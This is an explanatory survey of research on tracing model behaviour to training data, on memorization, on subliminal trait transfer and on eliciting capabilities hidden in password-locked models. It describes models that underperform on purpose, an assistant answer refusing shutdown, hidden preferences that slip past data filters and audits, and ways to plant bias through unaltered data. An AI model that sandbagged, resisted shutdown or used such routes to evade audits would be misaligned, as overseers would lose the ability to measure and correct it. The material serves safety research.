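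Unusual text scored highest. An announcement in capital letters, for example, scored 0.65. A news report about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. Two nearly identical pages about stock options scored only 0.036 each, because models that had not trained on them could still learn the template from similar pages.

Like LiRA, this measure therefore misses text with many near-copies, even if the model can reproduce it. The scores in this study are probably higher than they would be for a commercial model, because the researchers repeated the training data 60 times.

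The same method can measure attribution if a researcher tests the models on another text, *y*, instead of *x*. The difference between the two averages is then the influence of *x* on *y*.

### Estimating influence from a single model

Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a commercial model to trace one answer. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate a document's effect from one finished model. Let θ be the model's weights and *f* a measure of its output, such as the logarithm of the probability it gives an answer. Adding a document *z* to *N* training documents changes *f* by approximately

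$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The last term is the gradient of the model's loss on *z*. With the minus sign, it gives the direction in which training on *z* pushes the weights. *H* is the curvature of the loss on the whole training set, or how quickly that loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. Its inverse reduces the push on weights whose movement would sharply raise the loss on the other documents. The gradient of *f* converts the remaining movement into a change in the output. Reversing the sign of the result gives an estimate of the effect of removing the document.

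Suppose a model has a single weight, and training sets it to the average of the numbers in the data. If there are 1,000 numbers with an average of 4, adding an 8 raises the average by 0.003996, and the formula gives 0.004. If there are only three numbers with the same average, adding an 8 raises it by 1, but the formula gives 1.33. The formula assumes the weights move in a straight line, so it works best when each document has a small effect.

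The use of influence functions also assumes that there is one best setting of the weights and that training has reached it. Neither is true of language models, since many settings fit the data about equally well and developers stop training early. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the technique to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They acknowledge that influence functions poorly predict the effect of retraining neural networks.

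Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the formula as estimating something narrower: how the finished model would change if someone trained it a little more on *z* while keeping its weights and its other outputs close to their current values. This leaves out any effect a document had by changing the course of training, for example by helping the model develop a new way of solving problems. They tested their estimates against this narrower quantity, but did not test how well it represents real training.

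### Checking the estimates by retraining

The standard way to check influence scores against real training is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove a random part of the training data, retrain the model, and measure the output they want to explain. They also predict that output by adding up the influence scores of the documents that remain. They repeat this for many random subsets and calculate how well the predicted ranking of the outputs matches the actual ranking. A score of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are uncorrelated.

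*MAGIC* (2025) reports scores near 1 for its own method when it removed about 1% of the training data, while other methods often scored below 0.4. Its predictions were less accurate when it removed 20%, because the effects of so many documents no longer simply add up. Even an excellent method may therefore fail to predict the effect of removing all the fiction.

Researchers can't calculate this score for the full training of a large language model, which is expensive to run even once. The evidence from smaller tests is mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. The researchers blame the approximations that large models require, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has finished, and the assumption that a change in the weights reflects a change in behaviour.

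Ruis, Mozes and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading tasks (*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024). Removing the most influential documents and retraining reduced accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random. Influence scores therefore seem good enough for choosing which documents to investigate, but confirming the result still requires retraining.

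Newer methods need less computation, but they can add further approximation. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compresses the gradients, and one of its tests compares the resulting influence scores with scores from uncompressed gradients. Close agreement would show that compression changes the scores little, but both sets could still mispredict the effect of retraining the model on different data.

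*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the attribution method that supports the claim they want to make and ignore negative results from other methods.

### Looking up matching text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words in the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of training tokens, using a suffix array like the one Nasr and colleagues used to check extracted text. It finds the longest stretches of the output that appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the matching documents by how many relevant words they share with the output.

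Searching the training data for a sentence the model wrote can establish that the sentence was there, but not that any of the matching documents caused the model to write it.

Text lookup can also miss the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts an exact match, so a longer piece of code matches only in short fragments, which also appear in many unrelated files. OLMoTrace did better than the paper's own method on pieces of 7 tokens, but much worse on pieces longer than 15 tokens.

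### Facts and procedures

Influence functions can find documents that share few words with the output. Grosse and colleagues studied an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential documents, including one about Anglican bishops, shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential document was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay.

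Influence was also spread over many documents, which suggests that the models do not usually copy their answers from a few documents. But influence depended surprisingly heavily on word order. If the model has to complete "The first president of the United States was", a document that names George Washington before it mentions the presidency has almost no influence. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed documents with more influence than those they found.

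Ruis and colleagues used the same technique to compare factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with simple mathematics. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million documents by their influence on each answer. They then searched the top 500 documents for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one.

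Missing answers in the data don't fully explain this, since the researchers found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the 500 most influential. The influential documents more often showed how to do the calculation. When the larger model calculated the slope of a line, documents giving the method in code or mathematical notation were among the 100 most influential for all 20 questions. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others.

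The 5 million documents were a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rarer documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the influential documents were so relevant. If they are right, deleting every page that contains "(7 − 4) × 7 = 21" would not stop a model from solving the problem, because it learned the method from pages with other numbers.

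### A document can state a fact without teaching it

Even for facts, the documents that contain the answer are often not the ones that influence the model most. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens and searched all 365 million training passages in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They compared their influence method, TrackStar, with two ordinary search methods, BM25 (which matches shared words) and Gecko (which matches similar meaning).

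They couldn't retrain the model without each passage. Instead, they trained the finished model for one more step on a passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. These are the results for about 5,400 facts:

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top 10 | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 percentage points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 percentage points |
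| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 percentage points |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages that TrackStar found had more than twice as much effect on the model. For example, when the model correctly answered that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, TrackStar's top result was about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When the model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, the top result was about a professor in California named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed the city from the first name.

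Some of the results were noise, such as a podcast about comics and gaming for a question about where Cadillac was founded. The test also measures what the finished model can still learn from a passage. If the model learned a fact early in training, another passage stating it may have little effect, even though the model learned the fact from similar passages. The experiment therefore clearly shows that the two kinds of search find different documents, but it is weaker evidence about how the model first learned each fact.

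As models grew and trained on more text, the gap narrowed and TrackStar found more passages that stated the facts. Larger models may rely less on guesses from names and other partial clues.

### Tracing an unwanted behaviour

Developers can realistically check an attribution by retraining the model when the behaviour comes from a late, relatively short stage of training. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes such a case. The language model OLMo 2 7B had begun complying with some harmful requests that it previously refused, but only when the request also included an instruction about format, such as a word limit. The change appeared after training on 378,000 pairs of answers, each labelled to show which answer was better.

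To trace the cause, the researchers used the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. They measured how the activations differed between harmful answers and refusals, then looked for training pairs with a similar difference between the preferred and rejected answers. In many of the closest matches, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it.

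Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. Keeping the pairs but swapping their labels reduced it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematical ability. Once the researchers had built the tool, ranking all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for asking another language model to judge them. The cheapest method also gave the largest reduction overall, although the alternatives did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs.

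The retraining makes this much stronger evidence than a list of suspicious documents. But the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for, and much of that behaviour remained after they removed 8% of the data. If thousands of examples each encouraged a behaviour slightly, it would presumably be harder to remove this way.

*Concept Influence* (2026) also uses directions in a model's activations, to trace a general concept rather than one particular answer. The method is therefore less likely to pick documents just because their wording resembles that answer. The paper tests it on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations.

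Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origins of emergent misalignment in earlier training. They found activation patterns that caused it and searched a million web documents for related text. The search returned stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. These stories are a plausible source of the behaviour, but the search doesn't establish that a model trained without them would behave better.

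### A love of owls in a list of numbers

Someone who reads the training pairs Goodfire found can see why they might teach a model to comply with harmful requests. In 2025, Cloud and others described a phenomenon they called subliminal learning, where reading the data doesn't help. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often chose the owl.

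Telling the teacher model that it loves owls slightly changes the probabilities of the numbers it writes. The student model never sees that instruction, and a line of its training data might read "654, 823, 571, 298, 436". But when the student learns to imitate the teacher's probabilities, its weights also change in a way that makes it more likely to name an owl.

Cloud and others proved a mathematical result that helps explain this. According to the summary in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026), if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average. Cloud and others also trained a small image network to recognize handwritten digits. They then trained a student with the same starting weights on images of random noise, only to match some of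 the network's outputs other than its digit predictions. The student could recognize digits far better than chance, despite never having trained on images of them.

The theorem doesn't predict how strong the effect will be, and in language models it varies widely. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they trained all of its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only a very small adapter.

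Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded from similar results that subliminal learning is a fragile product of adapters, of which LoRA is the usual kind. Feng and colleagues found that it also appears when all the weights change, but only with vastly more data. Penalties that keep the student closer to the original model strengthened the effect, so a common way of limiting the side effects of fine-tuning could make this one worse.

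Nief and colleagues show that the effect can depend heavily on context. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a student model with a standard opening instruction that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, the student mentioned its teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, in 97.9% of answers. Without any instruction, the figure was 13.0%, close to the original model's 8.9%. An auditor who tested the student without the instruction could have concluded that it had picked up almost none of its teacher's preference for wolves.

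*Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that a teacher model given a preference through its instructions passed it on in only one of four models, and could not pass on a more complex message such as "AI is superior to humans". Transfer is also much weaker when the teacher and student come from different original models.

### Why filtering the data may not work

A company that trains on another model's output could try to remove whatever carries the preference. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tested this by comparing a teacher's lists with those of a neutral model. For example, a teacher with a preference for slugs used 8 slightly too often as the second digit. When they banned this, the teacher began to use 3 too often as the third digit, and when they banned that too, it used 8 too often as the third digit instead. Across two models and several kinds of output, a new excess appeared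 after the first ban in 102 of 192 cases. None appeared when the instructions were neutral.

The patterns an auditor can measure are also a poor guide to what the student learns. Kim and Choi found that teachers that preferred larger or faster animals wrote larger numbers, which suggests that the numbers carry some meaning. But when the researchers made the average size of the numbers equal, the student learned just as much. Their widest ban on digits reduced what the student learned to a quarter of its previous level, yet the lists from teachers that preferred ravens and those that preferred snails still differed 81% as much as before.

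In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue that the connection between numbers and animals is largely accidental. They added random noise to the weights of the original model before using it as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the preference from teacher to student, the noise should have weakened the effect, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This evidence is only suggestive, because the noise may also have changed how easily the models learn. It is consistent with Kim and Choi's finding that removing one meaningful pattern made no difference.

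Hadley and Gultepe point out that correct attribution would not solve this problem. Even if a developer traced a student's love of owls to the right 25,800 lists, reading them would not reveal why they had that effect. Removing any single list would probably change almost nothing, because the effect comes from the whole collection.

Feng and colleagues describe a method that can give a student model a bias using data that no biased model generated. The method selects examples from an existing dataset of answers and human preferences, choosing those to which a biased model would assign especially high probability. The student is then trained on the selected examples, which nobody has altered. An auditor who checks them one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

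In some studies, the hidden preference was easier to see than the researchers first thought. In phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as a love of the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes any answers that seem to refer to the preference. Student models trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference, even when they are built from a different model than the teacher. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading those remaining answers. Data that pass a filter can therefore still contain readable signs of the preference.

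*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) tested removing a sensitive name from everything the student model learns to predict. The student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its original level, because related words carried the preference. Scanning the finished student for words with unusually high probabilities could detect this. The same scan could not detect a tendency to agree with users' false statements, because that tendency isn't tied to a single word. It passed to the student at about 63% of the teacher's strength, and none of Madl's four audits detected it.

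Reading training data can therefore reveal that a model has trained on something dangerous, but finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the model is safe. When another model wrote the data, it also helps to know which one. In Goodfire's experiment, 20 models had written the answers, and removing all those written by the four worst produced the largest reduction, 84%. This didn't require judging each example, although the researchers needed their ranking to identify the four models.

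An auditor can also examine the student without using the number lists. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies hidden preferences from how fine-tuning changed the student's weights. It compares those changes with directions for particular words in the original model.

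## Looking for stored text and facts inside the network

Most of the tests so far use the text a model writes or the probabilities it assigns, and they can miss much of what it has memorized. Someone with the weights can also look inside the network, where any stored text must be. But nobody knows where a network stores a particular text, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found the right place.

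### Switching off neurons

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, units whose activations affect what the later layers compute. To find the neurons behind a memorized passage, researchers usually work as follows:

1. Give the model the start of a passage it can recite.
2. Score each neuron by how much it contributes to the correct continuation.
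3. Switch off the highest-scoring neurons.
4. Check whether the model can still recite that passage, and whether it can still recite others.

Researchers call this localization. If it works perfectly, the model loses the target passage and nothing else.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, compared five ways of scoring neurons. To have a known answer to check the scores against, they taught models new sentences, such as a definition of the gamma variant of the coronavirus, while letting only a random 0.1% or 1% of certain weights change. Whatever a model learned about a sentence therefore had to be in those weights.

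The best method, Hard Concrete, looks for a small set of neurons that is enough to reproduce the passage. When the new sentence was stored in 0.1% of the neurons and the method selected 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the right ones in three of the four models. But because it selected five times as many neurons as the sentence was stored in, at least four fifths of its selections were wrong.

Passages from a model's original training have no such answer key, so for these the researchers switched neurons off and measured the damage. The table shows what happened when they switched off 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia 6.9B. The figures are percentage-point drops in the share of tokens the model predicted correctly:

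| Method of choosing neurons | Drop on the target passage | Drop on other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Strongest activations | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Switching off random neurons had almost no effect, so the methods clearly find neurons that matter for recalling the target passage. But the two methods that most impaired recall of the target also most impaired recall of other passages. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one mailing address made the model worse at recalling other addresses, and there was similar overlap among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the methods picked the wrong neurons or the model uses the same ones for related passages, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

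Memorized passages also seem to be spread over many layers. In GPT-2 XL, switching off neurons across 47 layers erased much more of a passage than switching off the same number in almost any single layer. Researchers disagree about which layers matter most. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts studies that emphasize the early layers with one that reduced memorization by disabling components in the highest layers. Both views could be right, because disrupting any step between the stored information and the output can stop the model from reciting the passage.

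*LACUNA* (2026) applies the answer-key idea to unlearning. It provides models in which personal details were trained into known weights, so researchers can check whether an unlearning method changes those weights. As with other planted text, though, ordinary training might have stored the details differently.

### Passages the model partly works out

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, offer one explanation for why memorized text is hard to isolate. They made pairs of models by continuing to train copies of the same partly trained Pythia model. Both models in a pair trained on the same data, except that the researchers added new passages for one and used the other as a control.

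The control model had not seen the passages that the first model memorized, but it correctly predicted about a quarter of the roughly 2,000 tokens examined from them. A model can predict a closing bracket from the opening one, for example, without having memorized the passage.

For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied activations from the model that had memorized the passage into the control. Copying them at a single layer could make the control produce the next token or two of the passage, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful copies still worked when the control's own weights did that layer's computation. The first model was therefore reproducing the passage largely with mechanisms it would have had anyway. This experiment used a model with only 160 million parameters, and larger models may work differently.

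If recitation depends on general language ability, blocking one prompt may leave many others that work. Huang and colleagues tested this on passages that two unlearning methods were supposed to have removed from a small GPT-Neo model. The original prompts still produced 22% of the passages in full, and trying about 1,000 variations of each prompt raised the figure to 56%. Some variations included up to 20 more tokens of the passage, which made the task easier, but others only replaced a word with a similar one. Switching off selected neurons was more effective against the variations, though it often made the model repeat itself.

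### Separating recitation from reasoning

Localization starts from a passage the tester already knows the model can recite. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead looked for weights used for memorization in general. Their method relies on the curvature of the loss, as influence functions do.

Moving the weights in certain directions can sharply raise the loss on a memorized passage, because a small change is enough to spoil an exact recitation. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single text and zero for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The first direction looks flatter because its average curvature is 0.1, compared with 1 for the second.

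The researchers estimated the average curvature of OLMo 2 7B from about 20 million tokens of text. They then split some of the weight matrices in three late layers into components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{curvature}_{ij} \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

Here each *v* is a pattern in the activations entering the layer, and each *u* is a pattern in the gradients at its output. μ and λ measure how strong those patterns are across the data, and *C* is the weight on each pair. The researchers kept enough of the highest-curvature components to make up 60% of the total and set the rest to zero.

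The curvature-based edit cut the share of a set of memorized training passages that the model could recite word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method, which learns from examples of what to remove, did nearly as well on the training passages (6.0%), but the model could still recite 60.0% of the quotations. The curvature method was therefore much better at suppressing text that nobody had listed for removal. A simpler way of splitting the weights, which ignores curvature, did about as well on this model, with 3.0% for the passages and 17.5% for the quotations. It may pick out similar components, but its success makes the experiment weaker evidence for the theory about curvature.

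The edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics involving arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of facts. It dropped by 78% for companies' chief executives but hardly changed for common relations such as a country's largest city.

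The model may have memorized its sums, or arithmetic may depend on precise calculations that use weights few other tasks need. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The edit separates widely used weights from narrowly used ones, and memorized text is not the only thing that relies on narrowly used weights.

The method also doesn't produce a list of what the model has memorized. The researchers needed passages they already knew were memorized even to choose which layers to edit. They don't claim to have removed the text completely, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for image generators, using a different kind of curvature. That measure helped show when a model as a whole had begun to memorize, but not how many copies of a particular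 image were in the training data.

### Correct answers that never appear

Researchers often look for facts with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used one to test whether models hold facts that their outputs don't reveal.

They needed a definition of knowledge that would work for both outputs and activations. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. They then scored all the answers and calculated

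$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

An output-based score might be the probability that the model generates the answer, or the probability that it calls the answer correct when asked. An internal score comes from the probe. If the internal score gives a higher *K* than any output-based score, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

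One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although BMW makes an engine called the B58. There were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, so generation probability ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. Asking the model to judge each answer ranked five correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly, even though the model had not produced "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

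The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Averaged over three models, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B, mainly because Llama was fairly good at judging proposed answers. The researchers tried only three output-based scores and one wording of each question, so a better way of asking might narrow the gap.

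For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer, and in 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. The share was 7.2% when the correct answer also had to have a generation probability below 1%. A tester who relied on sampling would have concluded that the model didn't know these facts.

The probe still often chose wrong answers. Using it to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2%, the figure for greedy decoding, to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the samples whenever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%.

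### Whether the probe has learned the answers itself

Researchers train a probe on answers labelled correct or incorrect, so the probe could learn facts from the labels. A tester would then mistake the probe's knowledge for the model's.

Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by training the probe on 2,000 questions and removing any that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also checked that no training question gave away a test answer by asking about the other spouse. Their probe was linear, so it could only compute a weighted sum of the activations. Such a probe can hardly work out whom a singer married from other people's marriages, so these controls largely answer the simplest form of the objection.

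The probe might still have learned to favour answers the model is likely to give, rather than correct ones, because its correct training examples were the model's greedy answers and its incorrect ones came from much more random sampling. That shortcut would not explain the 9%, where the correct answers were too unlikely to appear even once.

It is harder to rule out that the probe scores real names higher. The added answers came from a database of real people and companies, while some of the model's wrong answers may have been invented. A probe that favored real names could rank the added answer first without any information about the fact. Using the correct answers to other questions as extra wrong candidates would help test this.

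Probe studies also need a blind baseline, as membership tests do. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small Qwen model answered yes to all 1,200 questions, but the correct answer to half of them was no. A probe on its activations distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.964. A classifier that used only the words of the questions reached 0.76, so much of the probe's improvement over guessing did not require access to the model. Researchers can check a probe more directly if they planted the hidden information themselves, as in experiments on password-locked models.

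Other studies avoid the objection by not using a probe. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token of the correct answer and tests whether the model can finish it. For comparison, it also supplies wrong first tokens that are about as likely and begin the same type of answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests whether a model can complete a fact in its original Wikipedia passage even when it can't answer a question about it. According to *On the Tip of the Tongue*, the Wikipedia study found that frontier models are limited more by recall than by what they have stored. These tests can show that a model holds more than ordinary questions reveal, but they would miss facts that no prompt in the study brings out.

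### Detecting memorized passages from activations

Probes for training membership have had mixed results. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested one on Hallinan and colleagues' benchmark of old and new Wikipedia articles. The best layer of Qwen2 7B gave an AUC of 0.78, well above a blind baseline. For Tulu 3, they used two sets of post-training data, with non-members held out from the same sources, and the best scores were only 0.553 and 0.605.

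Dates may explain some of this difference, even though the blind baseline did poorly. A classifier that uses only the words can't identify which facts in an article are new to the model, but the model's activations might reflect that a fact is unfamiliar, whether or not the model trained on the older version of the article.

Dai and colleagues also compared what a new classifier could extract from each layer with what the model's own output layer could extract. Ordinary fine-tuning increased both more for problems in the training set than for other problems. Other methods use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs, to bring out signs that a text was in the training set. These methods mainly affected what the output layer could extract. A text can therefore become easier to detect from a model's outputs even if the model hasn't stored more of it.

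In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) looked for a sign of memorization that different texts share. They paired each memorized text with an altered version. For example, they changed a software licence beginning "Permission is hereby granted" to say that permission was "explicitly denied". A probe trained on a single pair can succeed just by detecting the difference in wording, so they trained the probe on several pairs and tested it on a text left out of training.

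Two altered versions of a text also differ in wording, though the model has memorized neither. On Mistral 7B, a probe told such versions apart with about 0.8 accuracy in the middle layers. Rupa and Andy subtracted this accuracy from that of the main probe, which left an average gap of 0.19 to 0.35 across three models.

Some of that gap can't be memorization. An untrained Pythia model with random weights still had a gap of 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained version. The two gaps peaked in different layers, so training evidently added something, but the probe may partly respond to how natural the original texts are. Real licences that the model had never seen would be a better control than altered ones.

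The probe's signal also seems to have little to do with producing the text. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction the probe used from one layer's activations, the gap at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model recited the texts almost as well as before. They take this as evidence that the activations hold a trace of memorization separate from recitation. The probe may instead be detecting a by-product that the model doesn't need. If so, finding the trace would not show that anyone could recover the text.

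The same work shows that a probe can make text look erased when it isn't. After one edit to the model, a newly trained probe misclassified every test example. Reversing its answers would have made them all correct, but an auditor might take the zero accuracy as proof of erasure.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.78 to 0.93 for distinguishing memorized passages from others in two small models. It cautions that a direction a probe finds repeatedly may not cause memorization or work on other kinds of text.

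If researchers label passages as memorized because a model can recite them, a probe's good score on those labels doesn't show that it would detect passages the model has stored but can't recite. The Hubble models would allow a better test. A researcher could train a probe on texts that appeared 64 times in the training data, then test it on different texts that appeared once or four times. The controls would be randomly chosen texts that never appeared in the data.

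## Tests on models built to hide a capability

Researchers test which methods can detect a hidden ability by hiding one in a model, much as others plant random numbers in training data.

### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that hide a capability by fine-tuning a strong model on good answers to prompts that contained a password and on a much weaker model's poor answers to prompts that didn't. The coding version used a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and bad code from a Pythia model with 1 billion. The finished model programs well when the prompt contains the password and otherwise imitates the weaker model, so anyone with the password can measure the hidden ability directly.

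Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary, because the prompt would then supply the ability, just as a "Repeat after me" prompt supplies the text in a careless memorization test.

### What one good example can do

The researchers then tried to recover the abilities without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good solution often restored most of the hidden performance. A model can hardly learn to program from one solution, so the training must have restored an ability it already had, just as fine-tuning on Murakami restored recall of other writers' novels.

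Restoring performance on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution gives the model more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorize. Examples from one subject in a locked test usually restored performance in the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

However, when the fine-tuning examples came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own best. Adding more examples didn't close the gap. This is a problem for testing a model that is better at a task than any person or model available to write the examples.

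If testers can't write good solutions but can recognize them, they can reward the model for its own best attempts. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions per round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It worked poorly in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a Pythia model that almost never solved a problem, so there were few correct attempts to reward.

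Password locks may also be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues usually trained the strong model on the task just before locking it, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. When an ordinary model fails to show an ability it has, the failure might depend on context in much more complicated ways than a password lock does.

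### Changing activations instead of weights

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and others, 2025) compared several methods of elicitation. Its harder test models combined a password lock with circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's activations when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that the earlier study could recover hidden abilities with fine-tuning but not with activation steering. Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Prompting worked on some tasks, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

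In August 2026, Le and colleagues revised the earlier conclusion about steering. They compared a model's activations when it underperformed (locked) and when it answered honestly (unlocked), and found a direction along which the two states differed. In a small Qwen model, the activations measured about −28 along this direction when locked and about 68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the activations roughly 60% of the way to the unlocked value, then rose steeply. Earlier steering had added a fixed amount to the activations, which could easily leave them short of that threshold. Le and colleagues instead set the activations to their unlocked value at a few selected layers.

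The table shows how much of the gap between locked and unlocked performance this recovered. Values above 100% mean the model did slightly better than it had with the password.

| How the ability was hidden | Models | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Password, multiple-choice questions | Eleven, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | 94–101% |
| Password, models released with *The Elicitation Game* | Two Mistral models | 94% and 99% |
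| Password, models released with *The Elicitation Game* | Gemma 2 9B | 44% |
| Password, writing code | Three coding models | 92–105% |
| Password, writing code | One general model | 39% |
| Rewards for failing when the prompt looked like a test | Three | 95–101% |
| Password plus circuit-breaking | One design, four training runs | −11% |

On the eleven multiple-choice models, fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%, so steering matched it.

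The comparison is less even than it looks, because Le and colleagues usually found the honest value by running the model with its password, and an auditor who had the password could type it in instead of steering the model. When the researchers looked for the honest value without any password, steering recovered only about 28% of the gap.

A direction found with grade-school science questions also unlocked answers about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. So if an auditor could get a model to answer honestly on a harmless subject, a few of those answers might be enough to test the model on a dangerous one.

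The same direction can also detect underperformance. When the researchers fitted it on the science questions and tested it on the hazardous ones, its AUC was about 1.0 on two models. But it didn't transfer reliably between models instructed to answer wrongly and models fine-tuned with a password to hide their ability. The average AUC there was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing, and individual runs ranged from 0 to 1. An auditor who builds a detector by instructing a model to answer wrongly could therefore miss a model that has been fine-tuned to do so.

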